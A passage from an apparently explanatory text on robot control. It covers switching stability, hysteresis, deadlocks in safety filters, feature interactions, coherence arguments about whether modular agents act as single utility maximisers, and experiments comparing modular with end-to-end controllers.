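10 × e^(−0.2τ) < 1, so τ > 11.5 seconds

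The diverging rule switches every half second. The limit is barely stricter than necessary, because a rule that waited 11.4 seconds and then switched at the worst moment could still make the error grow.

Hespanha and Morse (1999), in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, proved that the pace only has to be slow on average. They limit the number of switches in any interval of T seconds to

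N₀ + T/τ

where N₀ allows for occasional bursts. For any finite set of stable linear modules, a large enough τ guarantees settling, whatever the value of N₀. The guarantee concerns the long run, however. With N₀ = 4, a badly timed burst could multiply the example's error by about 80 before it began to shrink, and by then the robot might have hit a wall.

Dwell times can also make a controller unsafe, since an obstacle module that has to wait 11.5 seconds to take control is useless. Hespanha and Morse warn that in some nonlinear machines the state can go to infinity before the controller is allowed to switch.

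### Chattering

The delivery robot's battery guard has no dwell time. Suppose charging adds one percentage point a minute and working uses half a point a minute. The robot reaches the charger at 18%, charges for two minutes until the gauge passes 20%, and leaves. Within seconds the gauge is back at 20%, so the robot turns round. It spends the rest of the day within a few metres of the charger. This is the same *chattering* that can affect safety filters.

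Colledanchise and Ögren give a test for chattering. Let s be the charge minus 20, so the guard is in control when s is negative and the task when s is positive. The boundary is free of chattering if the guard lowers s there or the task raises it, because at least one of them then moves the robot away from the boundary. Charging raises s and working lowers it, so the robot fails the test. Any guard fails if it pushes the machine back across a boundary that the task keeps pushing it towards.

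The usual fix is *hysteresis*, which means using separate thresholds for switching on and off. If the robot starts charging at 20% and stops at 90%, it charges for at least 70 minutes and then works for 140. The shortest time between switches is the gap between the thresholds divided by the charge's fastest rate of change, so hysteresis produces a dwell time without a timer. The gap must be wider than the gauge's jitter, or noise alone could push the reading back and forth across it. Hysteresis also requires memory, which a pure behaviour tree lacks.

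Some designs delay only the return to the task, so safety modules can still act at once. *A Behavior Tree-inspired programming language for autonomous agents* (2024) adds a "monitor" node that lets a low battery interrupt the task but does not let a rising battery level interrupt charging. *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* requires the risk to have been acceptable for T seconds before a learned controller resumes, and proves that its convergence theorem still holds with this delay. The supervisor on Nesti and colleagues' pendulum took control at one threshold and returned it at a safer one.

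Hespanha and Morse apply hysteresis to a supervisor that chooses among m controllers, each designed for a different model of the machine. The supervisor tracks each model's error in predicting the machine's output, and switches controllers only when another model's error, multiplied by 1 + h, is no larger than the current model's. This guarantees an average dwell time of log(1 + h)/(2λm), where λ sets how quickly old errors fade. Doubling the number of controllers therefore halves the guaranteed average dwell time unless the designer also changes h or λ.

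### Safe but stuck

A safety filter can leave a robot stuck without any switching between modules. Suppose the goal is at (0, 0) and a round pillar of radius 1.5 metres is centred at (0, 3). The robot starts at (0, 6), with the pillar directly between it and the goal, and its travel module commands the velocity (−x, −y), straight towards the goal. The filter removes only the part of the command that would take the robot into the pillar. At (0, 4.5) the whole command points into the pillar, so the filter removes all of it and the robot stays there permanently, safe but unable to reach the goal.

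A small nudge would free this robot, because part of the command would then point around the pillar. But the robot can stay stuck if the module corrects sideways errors more strongly, commanding (−ax, −y). At a small sideways offset x, the robot's velocity along the pillar is about (3 − a)x, so it slides away from the stuck point when a = 1 but back towards it from either side when a = 6. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada, 2020) simulated the case of a = 6 with a related controller that handles the goal and the obstacle in one optimisation. Even a robot that started at (4, 4), well clear of the pillar, failed to reach the goal.

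The problem is general. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* that a filter's stuck points always lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the filter exactly cancels the motion the original controller would produce. The positions of these points do not depend on the choice of barrier function or on the constant k that sets how early the filter acts, so retuning the filter can't remove them.

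For a single bounded obstacle in the plane, Mestres and colleagues also show that if every stuck point either attracts nearby states or is a *saddle*, which attracts only states on a thin line, there is one more saddle than there are attracting points. The number of stuck points is therefore odd, and there is always at least one. With a = 1, the pillar has a single saddle. With a = 6, it has an attracting point at (0, 4.5) and saddles at about (±1.37, 3.6), which mark how far round the pillar the trap extends.

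Filters can also give a machine a whole line of stuck points, make it drift away without limit, or make it circle an obstacle forever. Mestres and colleagues give examples of each. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) derives conditions for stuck points and unlimited drift in linear machines.

Reis and colleagues' remedy gradually rotates the directions in which the controller corrects errors as the robot nears the obstacle, so that the command never points straight into it. They prove that this leaves no stuck points on the boundary, for convex barrier functions and machines whose motors can push in every direction. The result is consistent with the odd-number theorem, which covers controllers whose command depends only on the robot's current state. Their controller uses memory to avoid deadlock, much as other controllers use it to avoid chattering. It stores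 the rotation as an extra variable, so the robot may receive different commands at the same spot.

Other remedies are partial. *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs* (2021) removes the stuck points that combined goal-and-safety controllers can create inside the safe set, but only some of those on its boundary. *On the Stability of Undesirable Equilibria in the Quadratic Program Framework* (2024) notes that one earlier method modifies the safety constraints, so a robot stuck at the boundary could leave the safe set. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes another method, which uses neural networks to predict how long a robot will be deadlocked and adjusts the filter while it runs. Mestres and colleagues' theorem implies that adjusting a single filter this way may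 help the robot avoid a stuck point but can't eliminate that point. A cruder option is an idle timer like the one on Brooks's robot.

### Features that nobody tested together

Suppose one team writes a module that keeps the delivery robot at least half a metre from every object, and another team writes one that parks it within 0.2 metres of a wireless charger. Each module passes its own tests. When both run on the same robot, the first module stops it half a metre from the charger, and it stays there until the battery is flat.

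Engineers call it a *feature interaction* when independently developed components affect each other in ways nobody anticipated. The telephone industry met this problem early, with features such as call forwarding and call blocking. If Ann blocks calls from Carl, and Carl rings Bob, whose phone forwards to Ann, it is unclear whether Ann's phone should ring. *Feature Specification and Refinement with State Transition Diagrams* (2014) defines two features as conflicting if a designer can add either one to a system alone but no version of the system can include both. The designer then has to change at least one of them.

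When features conflict, existing methods usually keep one and disable the others, according to *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions through Adaptive Requirement Weakening* (Chu, 2023). Disabling the distance rule near the charger would let the robot dock, but the robot might hit somebody standing there. Chu's method instead relaxes the requirements temporarily, so that each feature still does part of its job. Chu demonstrates it on drones. With this method, the delivery robot might accept a gap of 0.2 metres while docking and take longer to park. Someone would still have to check that the weaker rule is safe. With braking at 1 m/s², the robot can stop within 0.2 metres only from speeds below about 0.6 m/s, and a delay between checks lowers that limit further.

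Finding conflicts is harder than resolving them, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of modules. Each of n modules can interact with n − 1 others, and each pair needs checking once, so there are

n(n − 1)/2

pairs. Five modules make 10 pairs and ten make 45. Herbert's 40-odd behaviours made at least 780. Doubling the number of modules roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

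Checking every pair of modules may still miss a conflict. If three modules each need 40% of a computer's time, any two can run together but all three can't. A system of 40 modules has 9,880 groups of three to check. Designers can avoid much of this checking for a particular property by routing every command through one supervisor. For example, modules added to the untrusted side of a Simplex design can still stop one another from finishing the job, but they create no new pairs to check for collisions, provided they don't affect the supervisor's sensors, timing or backup.

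## Whether an agent made of modules must act as if it had one objective

A controller's modules can be safe, stable and free of conflicts without sharing a scale for weighing one module's job against another's. Some AI researchers argue that an agent whose choices fit no single scale will waste things it values, so a sufficiently capable agent will come to act as if it were maximising one score. If they are right, fixed priorities between modules suit only simple machines.

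### Four axioms and a money pump

The argument starts from *expected-utility theory*, which deals with choices between lotteries. A *lottery* is a set of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a trip that ends in a delivery 99.5% of the time and in a collision 0.5% of the time. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, set out the four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave in 1947:

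- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- *Independence*: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to the same gamble between Y and Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

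An agent satisfies all four if and only if we can give each outcome a number, its *utility*, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility.

The continuity axiom implies that collision risk can be weighed against progress. Suppose a robot prefers progress of 1.0 to progress of 0.4, and either to a collision. Some collision risk then makes the faster route exactly as good as the safe, slower one. If that risk is 0.005, the score from the corridor example (progress − w × risk) must have w = 0.6 / 0.005 = 120, the weight at which the robot's choice changed.

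The theorem itself does not mention waste. That part of the case comes from the *money pump*, the kind of losing series of trades that a coherent agent never makes. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* quotes the computer scientist Steve Omohundro on someone who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland, and who will spend a lot on taxis. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, reconstructs the full argument before attacking it:

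1. Unless an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than some alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. Such agents will therefore be representable as maximising expected utility.

### Risk first, deliveries second

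Suppose the delivery robot always takes the route with the lower collision risk, and compares the number of deliveries only if the risks are equal. Its preferences are transitive, because both risks and numbers of deliveries can be ranked from lower to higher. No series of trades it accepts can lead it back to the route it started with, since each trade either lowers the risk or adds deliveries at the same risk.

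It still breaks continuity. The robot prefers two safe deliveries to one, and one to a collision. It takes the two deliveries only if they carry no risk of collision, and otherwise takes the single safe one, so no level of risk makes the options equal. Shakerinava and colleagues call this pattern "Safety First".

No single real-valued score can reproduce this ranking if risk can take any value between 0 and 1. Suppose one could. At each level of risk, a route with two deliveries would score higher than a route with one, leaving a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different risks could not overlap, because every lower-risk route would outscore every higher-risk one. Each gap would contain a fraction, so there would be at least as many fractions as levels of risk. This is impossible, because there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than fractions.

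Real controllers round their estimates, which removes the difficulty. If the robot stores risk in steps of 0.001 and never makes more than 10 deliveries on a trip, then

deliveries − 20,000 × risk

gives the same ranking, because one step of risk outweighs 20 deliveries. The score exists, although no designer ever decided that a collision costs 20,000 deliveries.

Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent satisfying the other three axioms acts as if it maximised a list of numbers, compared the way a dictionary orders words. Even without rounding, the robot maximises such a list, (−risk, deliveries). Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to agents that collect rewards step by step, and show that the best policies keep many of the useful properties they have with a single score.

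In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four axioms but finds only an "almost" money pump against agents that violate continuity. The robot would give up nine of its ten deliveries to remove a collision risk of one in a billion, and would give up just as many to remove a risk of one in a trillion. Someone offering safer routes could therefore get it to give up nine deliveries for almost no reduction in risk. This isn't a sure loss, because the risk does fall, and Gustafsson grants that the principle the robot violates may be less compelling than the ban on ordinary money pumps.

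A more practical problem is that the estimated risks of two routes are almost never exactly equal, so deliveries would hardly ever affect the robot's choice. If staying in the charging bay carried no risk, the robot would always stay there, as it would with a very large w.

### A tolerance that goes round in a circle

The obvious fix is to ignore small differences in risk. Suppose the robot has three routes. If the risks of two routes differ by more than one percentage point, it takes the safer one, and otherwise it takes the one with more deliveries.

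| Route | Collision risk | Deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 1 |
| B | 0.8% | 2 |
| C | 1.6% | 3 |

B beats A, because their risks differ by only 0.8 points and B has more deliveries. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C, because their risks differ by 1.6 points. In Gustafsson's everyday version, a coffee drinker can't taste a difference of one lump of sugar, and so prefers the cup with less, but can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three.

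The cycle causes trouble even if the robot chooses only once. A simple program might go down a list of routes, keeping the better of each pair. With the list A, B, C it ends on C, and with C, B, A it ends on A. It always ends on the last route, because the better of the first two loses to the third. The arbitrary order of the list therefore determines how much risk the robot takes.

Whether the robot also wastes anything depends on how it reconsiders its route. If it picks a route in the morning and keeps to it, it loses nothing more. But suppose its planner suggests one alternative at a time while the robot is moving, and each change requires 5 metres of backtracking. The robot switches from A to B, B to C and C back to A, and has driven 15 metres for nothing. This can happen without anyone trying to exploit the robot, as long as choices recur, switching wastes some effort and the robot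 isn't committed to its last decision.

Foresight can prevent some losses. Suppose the robot starts with A and knows it will be offered B, then C, then A again for a little battery charge. It can work out that accepting C would lead it to pay for A, so it stops at B. Gustafsson's "Upfront Money Pump" defeats this kind of foresight. The robot starts with A and knows that it will get three offers in order, and that accepting one ends the series:

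1. keep A for good, for a little charge
2. switch to C
3. switch to B

At the third offer, the robot would choose B over A. The second offer is therefore a choice between C now and B later, and the robot would choose C. That makes the first offer a choice between A with a small loss and C later, and the robot chooses A because A is safer. It accepts a loss to get a route it could have kept without one by refusing every offer.

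This reasoning assumes that at each step the robot compares only the options still open. A robot that adopts a plan to refuse all three offers, and keeps to it, loses nothing. Gustafsson considers keeping to such a plan irrational because it means acting against one's preferences at the moment of choice. Even if this is right, an engineer can prevent the loss by adding the line "keep the current route until the trip ends".

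AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists four conditions that must hold before a flaw like this changes an agent. The agent must be able to detect the flaw, stand to lose enough to make it a priority, respond to the loss by becoming more consistent, and be able to alter its own preferences. A fixed corridor controller cannot detect the cycle or rewrite its rule, so it could repeat the cycle for years. An engineer can find the cycle in the logs and rewrite the rule, for example by sorting risks into fixed bands, such as 0 to 1% and 1 to 2%, and comparing the bands first. The order is then B, A, C, with no cycle, though a route whose estimated risk fluctuates around 1% will keep moving up and down the order.

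### Any behaviour maximises something

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection, which *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) describes and answers. For any agent, we can write a utility function that gives 1 if the agent does exactly what it actually does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. A situation here is the whole history so far. The agent maximises this function perfectly. Shah's example is a robot that only twitches. The textbook's delivery robot that turns left down a staircase also maximises a function of this kind, as does the robot that circles between A, B and C. An agent can therefore maximise some utility function over histories without having a goal in the ordinary sense.

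Whether an agent must act as if it had one objective depends on what counts as an outcome. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, considers a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 more to reach Berkeley and another $50 to return to San Francisco. If outcomes are whole histories, the traveller may like round trips. If they are snapshots of the world at one moment, the trip looks wasteful, but so does pursuing some sensible aims, because no snapshot shows whether someone has read a certain book every year for a thousand years, or whether a musician played the whole song before its last note.

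Snapshots have another problem. The traveller returns older, with new memories, so no one ever faces the same choice twice. Before calling anyone inconsistent, an observer has to decide which differences matter. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour, and prefers the informal idea of goal-directedness. (In a later note, Ngo doubts that the two definitions are useful but stands by the broad conclusion.) An engineer has an easier task than Ngo's observer, because the robot's specification lists risk, deliveries and charge as the things that matter, and by those measures the circling robot is wasting something.

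Defenders of the argument reply that Shah misses what the theorems constrain. In *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, Wentworth and Lorell (2024) give a proof that involves no traders or tricks, for an agent that cares only about the state of the world at some final time. Suppose a robot can get from any room to any other by evening, but its best policy is always to stay where it is. If it starts in the kitchen, it stays there although it could reach the office, so the kitchen must be at least as good as the office. If it starts in the office, the same reasoning shows that the office must be at least as good as the kitchen. This holds for every pair of rooms, so staying put is the best policy only if all rooms are equally good to the robot.

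The theorem holds only if nothing before the final time has value. Wentworth and Lorell agree that if earlier events can also have value, any policy is the best one for some set of values. A safety module that stops a robot half a metre from obstacles is concerned with those earlier events, so the theorem doesn't make it a mistake. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows the current state exactly. A robot that senses with a whisker and a sonar ring never does, and Wentworth and Lorell write that uncertainty about the state "completely destroys the proof".

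*What do people mean when they say that something will become more...* (2025) is sceptical of the claim but reaches a compatible view, that it can be defended only by restricting which utility functions an agent may have. The dispute is then about whether capable agents will care mainly about distant outcomes, which no axiom settles.

### Modules with a veto

A machine made of modules most naturally violates the completeness axiom. Suppose a safety module ranks routes by risk, a travel module ranks them by deliveries, and the robot changes route only if both approve. If the modules disagree about routes A and B, the robot keeps whichever one it already has. It is not indifferent between them, because lowering B's risk from 0.8% to 0.7% still doesn't make it switch from A to B. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and no utility function can represent it.

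An agent with such gaps can lose if it trades across them freely, for example by swapping A for B and then B for a slightly worse version of A. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. He proves that if the agent has transitive preferences and knows the offers in advance, this policy blocks every money pump for completeness and never makes the agent act against a preference. The agent must remember which options it refused. The robot with two vetoes doesn't need to, because it accepts only changes that leave neither module worse off.

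Thornley also checked the theorems that AI safety writers cite for the first step of the argument, and found that none establishes it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not mention dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so those arguments fail if completeness does.

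An agent that avoids losses can still do worse than it could have. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents*, imagine two people sharing a pizza who are offered new toppings at random and switch only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but John likes anchovy least and David likes it most. John therefore vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes one from anchovy to pepperoni.

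They could agree in advance that each will sometimes waive his veto, with the chances set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before. They would then get mushroom less often and pepperoni more often, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell infer that agents made of parts will tend to strike such bargains until the whole acts like a single maximiser. They also identify weak points in the argument, which assumes that the parties look ahead when they make the contract but not when they trade, and that they agree about which offers are likely.

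A robot's modules can't negotiate, but a designer or a training process could make the adjustment for them, as Wentworth and Lorell suggest for agents in general. The safety module would then allow some moves it now blocks, in exchange for safer routes elsewhere. Average risk and average deliveries might both improve, but the robot would no longer always stop half a metre from a trolley, a behaviour that was easy to check.

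### How strong is the pressure?

Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but argues that it can still make some behaviours more likely than others. An outsider may be able to explain an agent's actions as coherent, but that doesn't remove a conflict inside the agent. Grace compares two couples in parked cars. The first couple is enjoying the rest, while the second is stuck because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim. Both cars are stationary, but the second couple will probably drive off once they settle their argument.

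Inconsistent agents may likewise correct themselves, be corrected by their makers, or lose to more consistent rivals. Grace expects the resulting agent to resemble the original but waste less. An engineer who fixes the tolerance rule is far more likely to choose a consistent weight for risk than to make driving in circles one of the robot's goals. On this account, becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed. Grace doesn't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and notes that it hasn't made humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years.

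The pseudonymous writer DragonGod (2023), in *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, doubts that intelligent systems tend towards one fixed utility function. Humans and other animals seem to have values, such as fear, play and friendship, that influence decisions in particular contexts. Evolution favoured these because they helped survival and reproduction, yet animals value them for their own sake. DragonGod calls the essay low-confidence speculation, and animals provide little evidence about machines that people design differently. One commenter replied that agents may settle their inner conflicts without becoming maximisers overall. Another pointed out that an agent with changeable values could still build a maximiser.

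*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a serious drawback of the classical picture, which is that the agent must compare exponentially many possible futures. A robot that chooses among five moves each second has about 10⁴² possible sequences in one minute, too many to compare, so any real maximiser has to approximate. The paper also notes that reinforcement learning explicitly gives agents a numerical objective, which is a more direct reason to expect maximising than any coherence theorem.

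The case for goal-directed AI doesn't have to rest on the theorems. According to *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an agent that reaches distant targets in a surprising world will probably keep returning to its target whatever gets in the way. The delivery robot's behaviour tree does this on a small scale, since the robot goes back for a parcel that somebody has lifted out. But the robot copes only with setbacks its designer foresaw, and the argument concerns agents that can also cope with unforeseen ones. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* offers chess engines as a counterexample to the idea that such persistence must extend to everything an agent does, since they play far better than any human and pursue victory relentlessly, but only within the game.

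The pressure to act as if it had one objective therefore depends on what can change the agent. A fixed controller changes only when an engineer edits it, whereas training can change a learned one at every step. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews research finding that larger language models already largely satisfy the expected-utility axioms, with some violations.

### A utility function is not a forecast

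Whether a utility function fits an agent is a separate question from whether anyone can predict the agent. The three routes show how much the answers can differ. The first rule in the table uses the score deliveries − w × risk.

| Rule | Route chosen | Can one number rank every possible route? | What an observer needs besides the robot's estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on risk | C if w is below 125, A if it is above | Yes | The value of w |
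| Strict priority | A | No, if risk is continuous | Nothing |
| One-point tolerance | Whichever is last on the list | No | The order of the list |
| One-point bands | B | Yes | The edges of the bands |

The robot with strict priorities has no single score and is the easiest to predict. The robot that gives risk a weight w satisfies every axiom, but an observer who doesn't know w cannot predict whether it will take the safest route or the most dangerous one.

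Fitting a utility function to past choices gives only limited help in predicting new ones. Suppose an observer sees a robot choose C over A every day and correctly infers that w is below 125. A new route then opens with three deliveries and a 2.5% risk, and A is the only alternative. Both w = 70 and w = 100 fit the whole record, but the robot takes the new route if w = 70 and A if w = 100. Shah's function matches any record perfectly, but it can't be written down until the robot has acted.

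Knowing an agent's objective is useful even when nobody can follow its workings. A beginner who knows that a chess engine plays to win can predict the result of the game, though not the next move. If the robot in the corridor had an objective, an observer who knew it could predict which trips the robot was likely to attempt, which they can't do from the half-metre rule.

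## Experiments comparing separate modules with a single controller

Experimenters can compare a machine made of modules with one that has a single controller by giving both the same job. Coherence arguments don't settle which machine does it better.

### OBELIX and its boxes

In 1991 Mahadevan and Connell compared separate modules with a single controller on OBELIX, a round wheeled robot 30 centimetres across that had to push cardboard boxes around a cluttered laboratory. Connell had written Herbert's behaviours by hand, but OBELIX learned its own through reinforcement learning.

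The robot's eight sonar sensors supplied two bits each, one for an object 23 to 46 centimetres away and one for an object 46 to 76 centimetres away. Another bit came on when something touched the front of the robot, and the last when the motors strained because the robot was stuck. These 18 bits allow 262,144 situations. In each, the robot had five possible actions, which were to drive forward or to turn left or right by 22 or 45 degrees. That makes about 1.3 million combinations of situation and action, but a training run lasted only 2,000 steps, so the robot had to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. Mahadevan and Connell tried two algorithms for doing this. One treated situations as alike if few of their bits differed, and the other grouped them into statistical clusters.

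The modular version had three behaviours, each with its own reward:

| Module, from highest priority to lowest | When it applies | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Unwedge | The robot is stuck, and for 5 steps afterwards | +1 for getting free and moving forward, −3 for staying stuck |
| Push | The robot is pushing a box, and for 5 steps after losing it | +1 for moving forward in contact with the box, −3 for losing it |
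| Find | Always | +3 for a forward move that brings an object close in front, −1 if nothing is close |

Mahadevan and Connell wrote the priorities and the conditions themselves, and the robot learned only which action to take within each module. For comparison, they trained a single learner that was always in control. It received a reward of 1 for each step in which it pushed a box and 0 otherwise.

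With clustering, the modular learner pushed a box for 72 of the 2,000 steps and the single learner for 35. With the other algorithm, they pushed a box for 65 and 27 steps. All four numbers are low, which Mahadevan and Connell blame partly on how hard it is to detect boxes by sonar. They don't report how much the results varied between runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was luck.

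Unlike the comparison of Tooth with Herbert, this one kept the robot, the task and the learning algorithm the same. But the modular learner started with a task that a human had already divided up, and it received rewards far more often. It also had a little memory, because the five extra steps let it turn back to a box it had just lost. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Robotics by Exploiting the Subsumption Architecture*, Mahadevan and Connell (1991) give frequent rewards and a place to store recent history as the reasons for using modules. The experiment therefore supports the combination but doesn't show how much each part contributed.

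A fairer comparison might have given the single controller the sum of all three rewards. But that sum would give 3 for driving up to a box and only 1 for each step of pushing it, so the robot might learn to approach boxes over and over. Someone would have to weight the rewards against one another, which is the problem the corridor robot's designer had with w. Fixed priorities avoid this problem because they don't require comparing one module's reward with another's.

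### An animal with many needs

OBELIX had a single task, but *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection* (Tyrrell, 1993) simulated a small animal whose needs constantly conflict. The animal has to find water and three kinds of food, escape predators, avoid hazards such as cliffs, keep clean, return to its den at night and mate. It usually misperceives anything that isn't right beside it. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies.

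Tyrrell tested five designs in a standard world and three variants. He ran each about 1,650 times per world and spent roughly equal time tuning each design.

| Design | How it chooses an action | Matings, standard world | Matings, average of four worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives | The strongest need wins and picks the action | 6.44 | 6.23 |
| Lorenz's hydraulic model | Urges build up like water in a tank and drain when the animal acts on them | 2.39 | 2.71 |
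| Rigid hierarchy | One option wins at each level, down to the action | 6.69 | 6.11 |
| Maes's network | Activation spreads between linked actions | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Extended Rosenblatt and Payton network | Every need adds to the score of every relevant action, and the highest score wins | 8.09 | 8.31 |

Tyrrell's own extension of a robot controller won. It blends all the animal's goals in one calculation, which allows compromises. Suppose rich food lies beside a cliff and slightly poorer food lies in the open. An animal that considers only its hunger walks towards the cliff, while one that considers all its needs together chooses the safer food. However, a basic version of the same controller scored zero because it did not favour eating food over merely approaching it. Tyrrell had to add penalties for delay and uncertainty, and a new rule for combining inputs, before blending worked.

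In *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection*, Bryson tested a controller with a ranked list of goals against the winner. On every cycle, the controller starts at the top of the list and pursues the first goal whose trigger is true, much as a fallback does in a behaviour tree. Fleeing comes first, then mating, and sleep is near the bottom. Some goals, such as looking around for predators, are skipped for a few cycles after each turn so that lower ones can run. Bryson also ran both animals in versions of the four worlds with much less food.

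| World | Ranked goals, normal food | Blended goals, normal food | Ranked goals, scarce food | Blended goals, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered perception | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement and energy use | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

The ranked list won in three of the four worlds and lost clearly in the last, where running and mating use less energy. Its lead over all four worlds with normal food (8.51 to 8.31) was not statistically significant. The results with scarce food are more impressive because Tyrrell had not tuned the blend for scarcity and Bryson seems to have finished tuning the list before testing it there.

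The list was also much simpler. It had 26 thresholds, all but 6 set to one of four standard values, while the blend had 264 weights, 75 of which were neither 1 nor −1. Bryson could often watch the animal, spot a fault and correct it with one edit. For example, when cats kept killing the animal while it stood frozen, Bryson added a condition that stopped it from freezing near cats.

Other faults involved trade-offs and could not be fixed this way. An animal rarely mates if it runs from every suspected predator, but dies young if it ignores them. To balance these risks, Bryson tried random values for six thresholds in 4,400 trials and retested the best, which raised the score by 25%. Tyrrell had tuned the blend by hand, after automatic optimisation proved impossible. Bryson acknowledges that it was an advantage to come second and have a score to beat.

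So an animal can handle many conflicting goals well without weighing them all in one calculation. Tyrrell's rigid hierarchy also pursued one goal at a time but scored 6.69, well below the blend, so doing that isn't an advantage in itself. Bryson credits the frequent checks at the top of the list, but better tuning could explain some of the difference. Bryson's animal also did some blending on a small scale. When it chased a mate, the module that picked its direction took cliffs into account, much as Avoid did on Brooks's robot Allen.

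Both experiments are old and small by current standards. One involved at most a quarter of a million situations on a real robot, and the other involved a few hundred hand-set numbers in a simulation. Today's learned controllers have millions or billions of parameters.

### One network or a planner on top

A *vision-language-action model* is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs motor commands. Used alone, it is an *end-to-end* policy, with no separate task level. In a hierarchical design, a planner divides the job into steps and passes them one at a time to a lower controller. In 2025 and 2026, several teams compared the two designs.

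*VLA-OS* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has the most tightly controlled comparison. It compares three kinds of policy that use the same type of language model and were trained on the same demonstrations. On LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long tasks for a simulated arm, the policy that only produced actions succeeded 66.0% of the time. A single network that also learned to plan reached 73.3%, and a separate planner and controller reached 74.2%. On four other benchmarks, which included folding cloth with a real arm and assembling furniture, planning added between 3 and 8 percentage points, and the two planning designs again did about equally well.

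The 73.3% result makes it harder to credit the gain to an explicit task level, because that network practised planning only as an extra exercise during training and wrote no plan when it controlled the arm. When Gao and colleagues made the single network produce its plan before acting, its success rate fell below 66% for six of the seven kinds of plan they tried. The separate controller coped better with faulty plans because it still received the camera images and could correct for the faults. However, the hierarchy was slower to train and run, and it forgot old tasks faster than the action-only policy when it learned new ones.

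In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) found that a simple hierarchy could improve on an end-to-end model, but a carefully designed one did substantially better than either, both in simulation and on a real two-armed robot. Careful design helped most on long tasks and on instructions that take some reasoning to interpret.

In simulation, Hu and colleagues varied one component at a time. The planner's size hardly mattered, but letting it reason before answering helped throughout. They also compared rules for returning control to the planner. Using a detector to check whether the step was complete worked well, even with moderate errors, but the detector had access to the simulator's internal state, which no real robot has. Asking the planner to predict how long a step would take worked worst. Fine-tuning a small controller on the test environment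 made the hierarchy perform worse, probably because the controller became less able to follow rephrased instructions.

### When the lower level doesn't follow the plan

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang et al., 2026) compared three controllers on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, in which a simulated arm moves a stack of blocks without putting a larger block on a smaller one. The first combined a symbolic planner, which searches for a sequence of legal moves, with separately learned skills for picking up and placing blocks. The second was an end-to-end model, and the third was a version of that model that received each correct step from an outside planner.

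The three-block puzzle takes 7 moves and the four-block puzzle takes 15. If moves succeed independently, the chance of solving the three-block puzzle is the success rate for one move raised to the seventh power. The figures in the third column of the table are calculated this way, and the others are measured.

| Controller | One move | Three blocks, calculated | Three blocks, measured | Four blocks, measured |
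|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic planner with learned skills | 99% | 93% | 95% | 78% |
| End-to-end model | 87% | 38% | 34% | 0% |
| End-to-end model given each step | 59.6% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The reliability of single moves therefore explains nearly all of the difference with three blocks, and planning may have made no difference. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of the end-to-end failures with three blocks to imprecise movements.

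The four-block puzzle was new to all three controllers, and here planning did matter. With a success rate of 87% per move, the end-to-end model should have solved it about 12% of the time if it had used the right sequence. Instead it began the three-block solution it had learned. The version with an outside planner was instructed to move the first block to the middle platform, but it also began the three-block solution and moved the block to the right-hand platform. This shows that an explicit task level doesn't help if the lower controller doesn't follow its instructions.

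As with OBELIX, the modular controller had some human help. People labelled the transitions between stages in its demonstrations, and it had a separately trained object detector. But it learned from 50 demonstrations of stacking, whereas the end-to-end model had 300 that included complete solutions to the puzzle.

### Where end-to-end training wins

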